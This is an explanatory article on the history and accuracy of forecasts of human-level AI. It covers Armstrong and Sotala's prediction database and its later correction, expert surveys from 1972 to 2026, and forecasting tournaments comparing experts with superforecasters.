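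The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives a more extreme example. Armstrong's method could put the forecasts "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the two probably mean much the same thing.

Armstrong published the spreadsheet, along with a copy without his estimates, and encouraged others to make their own. The forecasts include one he made in 2007, which put AI in 2207, but by 2012 he no longer stood by it.

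### The findings of 2012

The dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years in the 2014 study by Armstrong and colleagues. That figure leaves out seven forecasts for dates after 2100, so the full spread is larger. Two forecasts were often fifty years apart, which Armstrong and Sotala took as strong evidence that experts were not forecasting well.

The figure of 26 years measures more than disagreement, because people made these forecasts over six decades. If everyone had always said that AI was 20 years away, forecasts from 1960 would have given 1980 and forecasts from 2010 would have given 2030, so the dates would have varied a lot even though everyone agreed about the wait. The gaps of fifty years are better evidence of disagreement when the two forecasts come from about the same time.

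Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 of the forecasts "expert" and 33 "non-expert". Of the expert forecasts, 21 (34 per cent) placed AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, as did 13 (39 per cent) of the non-expert ones. Armstrong had already compared the groups in a 2012 blog post, *AI timeline predictions*. The only differences he could see were that the experts had a small second peak at 50 years and that the non-experts were more likely to go beyond 75. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that both groups chose their dates through similar psychological processes.

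By 2012, 15 of the forecasts had failed, and these clustered in the same way. Armstrong argued in the blog post that unbiased, well-informed modern experts would be extraordinarily unlikely to produce the same pattern as their mistaken predecessors. He accepted that AI might be imminent this time, but thought it more likely that experts still had the old biases.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because forecasts of a short wait are the first to fail. Somebody who predicted in 1995 that AI would take 50 years could not have been proved wrong by 2012. Armstrong noticed that none of the failed forecasts predicted a very long wait, and explained that nobody in the database had looked more than 50 years ahead before the 1990s. Early sceptics tended to call AI impossible, so he had no date to plot for them. The early forecasts therefore come mostly from people who expected AI, and exclude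 critics like Dreyfus.

### Predicting AI for the end of one's own life

Some people suspect that forecasters choose dates that suit them personally. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed that people predict a technology that could save them from death will arrive just before they would otherwise die. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the writer Joel Garreau.

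Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts. If the law held, most predicted dates would have been close to the forecaster's expected year of death. Only 12 of the 55 (22 per cent) were within five years of it. An earlier count in *AI timeline predictions* had found 6 out of 37, or 16 per cent.

Some predicted dates will fall near the forecaster's death by chance. If the gaps between the two were spread evenly over 50 years, a ten-year window would contain a fifth of them. The 50-year span is only a rough guess, but it shows that 22 per cent is unremarkable.

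The law also implies that older people should predict shorter waits. A 30-year-old with 50 years to live would predict AI in about 50 years, and a 70-year-old with 15 years to live would predict it in about 15. In an edited version of the database, AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. A few forecasts of several centuries could hide a relationship in such a small sample, but neither test supports the law.

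### The misread column

Armstrong presented his and Sotala's results at a conference in 2012. He said they had also assessed the forecasters' expertise, to separate people who knew what they were talking about from writers and journalists. However, the spreadsheet they published has no column for this assessment.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, worked out how the error had probably happened. She found eight columns that recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, including one for causal models, one for the outside view, and one for "expert authority". That last label seems to have covered experts who relied on their own unexplained intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An expert who gave a model or an argument would not have received it.

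The label appeared on 62 forecasts and not on the other 33, which matches the study's numbers of experts and non-experts. Sotala suggested that he and Armstrong must have mistaken the column for a record of who was an expert, and both accepted that the finding was an error.

As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good, Jürgen Schmidhuber and the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks each count as an expert for at least one forecast and a non-expert for at least one other. These repeat entries make up a little over 10 per cent of the data. The non-experts also include the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, while the experts include Brad Darrach, the journalist who published the disputed Minsky quotation.

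The study had therefore compared forecasts based on expert intuition with all other forecasts. Grace did not think the similarity between them meant much, because whether forecasters give reasons is fairly random. Kurzweil, for example, gives much the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends.

Grace could find the mistake only because Armstrong had made the data public. When a reader asked how she had noticed it, she could not remember exactly, but guessed that she had wanted to repeat the comparison without some unsuitable entries and could not find the column she needed.

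### What falls and what survives

The correction removes the evidence that experts and non-experts give the same dates, including both the comparison of 34 with 39 per cent and the 2014 study's comparison of standard deviations, which were 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. The data cannot support Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that there seemed to be "no such thing as an 'AI expert' for timeline predictions".

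The correction also does not show that experts forecast better. Grace noticed only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, besides about 30 that were dubious for other reasons, so a correct split might have given similar results. She did not have time to classify all the forecasters and repeat the analysis.

The error does not affect the findings about the 95 forecasts as a whole, since they do not depend on who was an expert. The predicted dates vary widely, many fall about 20 years after the forecast was made, failed forecasts resemble the rest, and the data do not support the Maes-Garreau law. Nor does the error affect the psychological reasons to expect poor forecasts of AI, which come from research on other tasks.

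Even if the finding that experts and non-experts agree had been correct, it would have been weak evidence against the experts. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that non-experts may get their dates from experts. The two groups would then agree however much the experts knew.

The uncorrected claim is still easy to find. It is in the abstract of the 2012 study and among the main conclusions of the 2014 study. Armstrong updated the life expectancy figures in *AI timeline predictions*, but the post's summary still states that experts and non-experts differ little. A Canadian website and an online bibliography reprint Armstrong and Sotala's abstract with the claim in it. Readers who find the claim there would have to find Grace's correction elsewhere.

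### A cleaner set of 65 forecasts

AI Impacts edited the database to make it better for comparing individuals. It removed duplicates, entries that were not about general AI, and repeat forecasts that one person had made within ten years. It also removed survey results. Each survey had counted as one forecast, even a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists. After AI Impacts added some missing forecasts, the set had 65.

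AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single date for each forecast with two: the latest year in which the forecast implies AI is still less likely than not, and the earliest year from which it implies AI is more likely than not. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first date, while "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. The medians were 2033 and 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method.

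The second date can be much later than the forecaster expects. If someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, AI Impacts would record the date as 3000, even if that person expects AI within decades.

AI Impacts sorted the forecasters into four groups: researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who try to build machines with human-level abilities; other AI researchers, most of whom work on narrower tasks; futurists; and everyone else. In Grace's article, Armstrong used this grouping to produce figures that could replace the faulty comparison. The table shows Armstrong's figures beside AI Impacts' median dates. Both sets use the year from which AI becomes more likely than not.

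| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts before 2000 | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | No forecasts | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 1988 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2036 | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2024 | 2042 |

The groups' forecasts no longer look alike. Since 2000, the median AGI researcher has expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than the median researcher in other parts of AI. Both groups can reasonably be called experts, so a comparison of experts with non-experts would depend heavily on which experts it included.

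Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts, so the 54 per cent for AGI researchers would be 7 out of 13 and the 13 per cent for "others" would be 1 out of 8. If AGI researchers and other AI researchers were equally likely to choose 10 to 25 years, chance alone would give the AGI researchers a lead at least this large about one time in nine.

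The medians from before 2000 are even less reliable. AI researchers seem to have been more optimistic than futurists by over 40 years, but the medians are based on only seven AI researchers and eight futurists. The AI researchers also made most of their forecasts much earlier, so a similar predicted wait gave an earlier date.

A real difference between the groups would not show which was right. People who think human-level AI is close have more reason to work on it, which would make AGI researchers optimistic whatever the facts. But *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, points out that AGI research may really be promising, and that those closest to it may be the first to see this.

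### Where the forecasts came from

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by the forecasters' social connections and found that three groups supplied about 70 per cent of them. The earliest AI scientists made 5, all before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s around mailing lists such as Extropy Chat. The blogger Alexander Kruel collected 23 more in interviews in 2011 and 2012.

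The three named groups add up to 46 forecasts. Muehlhauser also lists 29 "other" forecasts, but this would bring the total to 75. The 29 is probably a slip for 19, since 46 is 71 per cent of 65 but only 61 per cent of 75.

Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But he asked them roughly the same questions within a short period, so Muehlhauser thought their answers were more like a survey than independent public forecasts. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was active on Extropy Chat. The people who built the database for MIRI may simply have found the forecasts made in communities close to their own.

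Muehlhauser came across several suitable forecasts missing from the collection and suspected there were many more. A search by people with contacts in machine learning might have produced quite different dates. He argued against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in these forecasts. That caution also applies to the findings that survived Grace's correction.

### Public statements and surveys

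Someone who thinks AI is near has more reason to write about it than someone who thinks it is centuries away. A reader of *AI timeline predictions* suggested separating the forecasts people volunteered from those they were asked for. AI Impacts did something similar by comparing the public statements with surveys of similar people.

In three of the seven comparisons, the survey's median date was later than the dates in the public statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within their range. AI Impacts estimated that people who volunteer a forecast give dates for AI roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey.

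The largest gap, 23 years, is doubtful. It is the difference between a survey median of 2085 and a figure of 2062 for forecasters outside AI and futurism, but AI Impacts gives 2101 for the same group's forecasts since 2000. With that date, the survey median would be 16 years earlier than the statements, not 23 years later. AI Impacts does not explain the difference, though the 2062 figure may include forecasts from before 2000. The comparison that gives an 11-year gap uses Kruel's interviews as the survey, even though they are also among the public statements. A bias towards early dates is plausible, but these figures are not a reliable measure of its size.

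### Always 20 years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala described a possible motive for predicting such a date. It makes the forecaster's work seem relevant, but nobody can prove the forecast false during the forecaster's current career. Bostrom similarly called 20 years a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change.

The original 95 forecasts did cluster, with 34 of them for 16 to 25 years ahead. If the 83 forecasts for no more than about 75 years ahead had been evenly spread, only about 11 would have fallen in any ten-year band. However, nearly two thirds of the 95 were outside the 16-to-25-year band, so it is a large exaggeration to say that forecasts always fall within it. Armstrong's later figures show a weaker cluster, because he again found 36 per cent of forecasts in the favoured range, but that range was now wider,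 at 10 to 25 years.

Unbiased forecasters could also produce a steady gap of 20 years. Suppose AI needs a discovery that has the same chance of happening every year, about 3.4 per cent, which makes the chance of its happening within 20 years one half. If 20 years pass without the discovery, the chance of making it in the next 20 is still one half. An unbiased forecaster would give the same wait again, just as a physicist gives the same half-life for a radioactive atom however long it has already lasted.

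On these assumptions, there is a one in eight chance that people will still be waiting after 60 years. But such a long wait should make forecasters doubt the 3.4 per cent figure and lengthen their estimates, unless they have learned something encouraging in the meantime. A constant gap is therefore some evidence that forecasters did not learn enough from past failures, though it does not show that they chose dates to protect their careers.

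The gap may not even have stayed constant. AI Impacts found similar waits in forecasts made before and after 2000, but most of the 65 were made within 20 years of one another, which left little time for opinion to change. Muehlhauser found only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on estimates of when computers would match the power of the brain, so they can hardly show what people usually predicted during those two decades.

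The earliest forecasts were more optimistic than the later ones. All six from before 1980 predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling above or below the median, all six would fall below it once in 64 times. These six, like the rest of the collection, may not be typical of what people thought at the time, but they suggest that the usual predicted wait grew longer after the first failures, as it should have.

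The career motive does not clearly explain why forecasters would choose 20 years either. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* compared AI forecasters with economists at banks, who also want to attract attention without damaging their reputations. The participant had never seen an explicit economic forecast for more than ten years ahead, and many economists stop before five. If similar incentives can lead to five-year forecasts in one field and 20-year forecasts in another, a 20-year forecast is weak evidence of the motive.

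Someone who heard in 1960, 1980 and 2000 that AI was 20 years away had good reason to distrust the next such forecast. The 1960 and 1980 forecasts were wrong by any usual definition of human-level AI, even if each was reasonable at the time. Forecasts made in 2012 that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years give dates from 2028 to 2037, so it is too early to count them as failures.

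## Surveys of AI researchers from 1972 to 2026

Many of the forecasts in that collection came from people who had chosen to publish a date. A survey also reaches researchers who would never have published one, which should reduce the bias towards early dates seen in public statements. Everyone answers the same question at about the same time, so nobody has to decide afterwards what "within thirty years" meant. But most researchers ignore the invitation, so respondents are still partly self-selected.

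### The 1972 survey

The earliest known survey of experts on human-level AI dates from 1972. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of a human adult. Michie offered the results only as a sample of opinion, because he thought nobody had an objective basis for predicting how fast the field would develop.

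Muehlhauser reports that 27 per cent expected such a system within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years (the total is 101 because of rounding). The respondents do not seem to have said how confident they were. AI Impacts reports that 63 of them answered this question, apparently by choosing from five options, so people who expected a wait of 35 years may have ticked 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* also reports that almost all participants expected to wait more than 20 years, which conflicts with Muehlhauser's figure of 27 per cent.

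The people who chose 20 years or less were wrong by the end of 1992. Those who chose 20 to 50 years were wrong by the end of 2022, unless the chatbots of that year count as having the intelligence of a human adult. If they don't, about 59 per cent of the answers were too early. The remaining 42 per cent have not failed, but "more than 50 years" covers every date after 2022, so that answer had little risk of being wrong. The share of failed answers also depends on when it is calculated. When AI Impacts looked at the survey in 2015, almost three quarters of the answers could still have come true.

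The median respondent in the 1972 survey expected human-level AI in about 50 years, or around 2022. If it arrives in 2042, the date in AI Impacts' latest survey, that prediction will have been about 20 years too early for an event that was 70 years away.

The famous forecasts of the time were less accurate. Simon had said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and Good wrote in 1970 that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in about 1994. Muehlhauser also quotes Hans Moravec's claim that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Good's forecast is the fairest to compare with the survey because he made it only two years earlier. He predicted a wait of 24 years, about half the survey's median.

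The survey also casts more doubt on the 1970 *Life* article that attributed the three-to-eight-year forecast to Minsky. According to the article, other AI researchers commonly said they needed 15 years. Two years later, only about a quarter of the surveyed researchers expected human-level AI within 20 years. Researchers may have become more cautious, but a simpler explanation is that the reporter was less reliable than most.

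No comparable survey exists from 1960, so nobody can tell whether Simon's views were typical when he stated them. By 1972 researchers had seen his ten-year forecasts fail.

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked experts about events that would be easier to check. For *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, they listed hypothetical AI products and asked when each would exist as a prototype and when it would go on sale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between them. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on human-level AI until 2005.

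### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run the longest series of such surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) states that the questions stayed nearly identical over the first three rounds, so the answers can be compared.

The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption, to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt, and to ignore jobs such as jury service in which being human is itself an advantage. *AI Impacts Survey*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that this is a very high bar, since "every task" includes physical work and the machines must be cheaper as well as better.

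AI Impacts asked some respondents a different question, about when machines could fully automate every occupation. The table gives the year by which each outcome had a 50 per cent chance in the combined forecast.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
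| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over the whole series, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, so these researchers did not keep predicting the same number of years.

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. They received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. Portfolio gives the date from the 2022 survey as 2059, a year earlier than the table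 does.

The response rate was 21 per cent in 2016 and 17 per cent in 2022. A low rate does not distort the result if the people who reply resemble those who don't, and in 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups had replied at similar rates. The people who didn't reply may still have different opinions about AI, which nobody has measured. According to Portfolio, the organisers think the latest survey includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to find respondents.

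The headline dates also depend on calculations that readers rarely see. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2035. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that both steps involve judgement calls. Suppose half the respondents are nearly sure of a date around 2035 and the other half are nearly sure of a date around 2135. The average of their curves stays close to 50 per cent for most of a century, so a few respondents, or a small change in how the analyst draws the curves, could move the headline date by decades.

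### Tasks and occupations

The gap between the two questions is the strangest result of the series. In every survey, the date for occupations was more than 50 years later than the date for tasks. It should be no later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on LessWrong, explains that different participants answered the two questions, so individuals did not necessarily contradict themselves. But forecasts of almost the same event by two large groups of researchers from the same conferences should not differ by half a century.

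The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. The blogger Alexander notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the question about all occupations came at the end of a list about particular ones. Someone who has just considered how a machine would do several specific jobs may find it harder to imagine machines doing every job. Portfolio reports that the organisers do not know why the gap is so large.

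Alexander thinks many respondents had no settled view. A researcher who improves image recognition may never have considered when machines will do everything, and so may make up an answer on the spot. Alexander compares this with a 2010 poll in which more people supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals".

A second inconsistency appeared in 2016, when AI Impacts asked some questions in two forms. Respondents said AI would have a 50 per cent chance of classifying images in a certain way by 2020, but when asked how likely it was to do so by 2026, they also said 50 per cent. If the first answer was right, the second should have been higher, because it allowed six more years.

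Wording does not always have such an effect. In the 2024 survey, respondents to a general question put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 18.3 per cent on average. When answers to two other versions of the question were included, the average was 18.2 per cent. Wording seems to affect predicted dates for human-level AI in particular, and perhaps predictions of distant dates in general.

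Definitions add more uncertainty. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those polled, 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. The sample is small and may not be typical, but the definition helps explain the large gap between these answers and 2042, since "a wide range of intellectual tasks" is much less than "every task".

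### Milestones that people can check

AI Impacts also asked when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones. Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, using three judges for at least some of the decisions. The table shows some of his results. A grade of "not yet" means not by 2023, and AI systems have become much more capable since.

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 survey | Median date in 2022 survey | Alexander's grade |
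|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not yet |
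| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not yet |

Alexander found no overall bias in the 2016 forecasts. By his count, six milestones arrived earlier than expected and six later, and only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside the respondents' 90 per cent ranges.

The even split depends on how the milestones are counted. If misses of a year or less count, his dates give six early and eight late. Two of the six early milestones, transcribing speech and building a three-dimensional model from a video, are marked "not yet" in his table for the 2022 survey, and leaving them out would give four early and eight late. The 2016 panel was certainly not far too pessimistic, but it may have been slightly too optimistic.

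The 2022 forecasts look much worse. Nine milestones happened earlier than the median forecast and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90 per cent ranges. Some had happened before the survey. For example, a program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the 2022 respondents didn't expect a machine to play that well until 2027. AI Impacts had kept the old questions so that the surveys could be compared, and the respondents may have assumed that none of the milestones they were asked about had already been reached.

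That excuse does not apply to the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey ended. The respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. There was almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks and the actual order.

The count of nine early and none late is still misleading. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so when Alexander graded it in 2023, milestones could have arrived early but not late. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, has the same problem. The survey's respondents gave several milestones at least an even chance by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and writing a song that passes for one by a popular musician. Until 2029, a critic can count any of these as early but none as late.

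The 90 per cent ranges provide a better test, because they imply how many milestones should arrive very early. The survey had 29 milestones, excluding three that AI had already mastered (poker, Python and an image classification task). If respondents gave each of the 29 less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving so soon, no more than about three should have done so, but ChatGPT reached five. However, because one program reached all five at once, they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate errors.

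Alexander suggests that respondents choose a wait that sounds right for the difficulty of the task. They put a fairly hard problem about six years away whether they are asked in 2016 or 2022. If it is solved in 2023, the first forecast is off by about one year and the second by about five. The evidence partly supports him. Between the two surveys, the forecast for the typical milestone moved three years later, half the six-year shift that a fixed wait would produce. However, the forecast for the Putnam contest moved 24 years earlier, and the forecast for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal moved 29 years earlier, from 2066 to 2037.

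### The Metaculus tournament

Researchers are not chosen for their skill at forecasting. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasting site Metaculus to run a prize tournament on AI progress for people who make forecasts regularly. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

For each question, the forecasters assigned probabilities to a range of possible values. Over all 69 questions, the true value fell above the middle of the range about as often as below it, as it should if the forecasters were unbiased. Prieto therefore found no sign that they generally expected AI to progress too fast or too slowly.

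When he separated the questions by subject, he found that the forecasts had shown no overall bias because their errors went in opposite directions. AI systems scored higher on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, than the forecasters had expected. Computing power and the number of research papers grew less than expected. Economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than forecast, but that difference could have been due to chance.

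AI may have been improving quickly on tests while its wider effects lagged behind, but Prieto warns against relying on this interpretation. Some questions about computing power were about a ranking of the world's largest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations and not for AI. Counts of new papers over six months can depend on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

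The forecasts were not very accurate. About 70 per cent beat an even spread of probability over the permitted range. The average score was 0.70, where zero matches an even spread, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. When the forecasters were too optimistic, they were often badly wrong. The true value was more likely to be in the lowest tenth of their range than in the next four tenths. Forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts less than a year ahead, which suggests that lack of time was not the main difficulty.

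Alexander cites another comparison, in which the forecaster Vasco Grilo tested Metaculus forecasts against a simple statistical rule on 1,373 yes-or-no questions. The forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points overall but by only 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI. Alexander says the advantage on AI questions was about half as large as the overall advantage, but by these figures it was about 70 per cent as large. Either AI is harder to forecast than other subjects, or people ask harder questions about it.

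### Experts and trained forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to experts and to superforecasters, people who have given unusually accurate answers in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* describes the Institute's panel of computer scientists, economists, people from the technology industry and superforecasters. The Institute collects their answers every month, along with answers from the public.

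The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. Some questions used a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI can complete with a given success rate. At the start of the survey, the best AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half.

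| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI reaches eight hours, with 50 per cent probability | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

All three groups gave similar forecasts for the next eight months, but their longer forecasts were far apart. The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, the length would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the experts answered 2030. They may have expected a slowdown, or they may have treated the second question separately and chosen a date that sounded reasonable. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so later respondents could have used information that earlier ones lacked.

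In the same survey, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The Institute required a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical. That is demanding, but easier than AI Impacts' milestone of doing every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. Yet AI Impacts' respondents, surveyed more than a year earlier, had given the harder milestone an earlier date, 2042. The groups and questions differed, so this does not show that either group is wrong, but it does show that the exact year means little.

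In 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, but a few years earlier they had expected slower progress. In a tournament that the Institute held in 2022, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025, about five years before the experts' date and ten years before the superforecasters'. A single question cannot settle which group forecasts AI better, but this result gives no reason to think that general forecasting skill makes up for a lack of technical knowledge when forecasting AI.

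The Institute's work also shows how easily readers can mistake what a survey measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first misreported one result, an error discussed in comments on it and since corrected. The question had asked respondents to predict how panel members would later judge AI's progress, not to give their own probabilities. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and so would answer 25 per cent while giving rapid progress a probability of zero.

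### Whether the direction of error has reversed

AI's founders expected progress much sooner than it came, but since 2022 machines have done some things sooner than surveyed experts expected. These errors are not directly comparable, because the first concerns dates for human-level AI and the second concerns scores on particular tests. Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980, and they could not. The 2016 survey gave 2061 as the date when machines will be able to do every task, and nobody can yet say whether that is too early or too late.

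Simon and Newell's 1957 forecasts are more comparable to the recent milestone forecasts, because they named particular achievements and gave them ten years. The closest equivalents in chess and mathematics came about 30 years late. Some milestones in the 2016 survey came earlier than predicted and others later, while several in the 2022 survey came years early. So on fairly similar questions, the error shifted from expecting achievements too soon to expecting them too late.

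Two people making bold public forecasts might be less typical of AI researchers than a panel of hundreds, but this is unlikely to explain the whole change. The 1972 survey also polled a panel, and most of its respondents expected human-level AI too soon.

The change is uneven, though. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were too cautious about simple programming but too optimistic about laundry and Angry Birds, and the Metaculus forecasters erred in opposite directions on benchmarks and computing power. Benchmarks give engineers a fixed target and a score to improve, which ordinary jobs lack. AI may therefore keep beating forecasts of test results while falling short of forecasts about jobs.

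The closest comparison between forecasts of human-level AI is in how forecasters revised their dates. In 1962 Good predicted 1978, but by 1970 he had moved his estimate back to about 1994. AI Impacts' respondents, answering nearly the same question each time, moved theirs forward, from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024. This shows that researchers now think their earlier dates were too late, but not that the new dates are better.

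Even when machines can do every task, whether the experts' predictions were too early or too late will depend on which question one scores. If machines reach that point in 2070, the researchers who were asked in 2016 about tasks will have been nine years too early, and those who were asked about occupations will have been 68 years too late.
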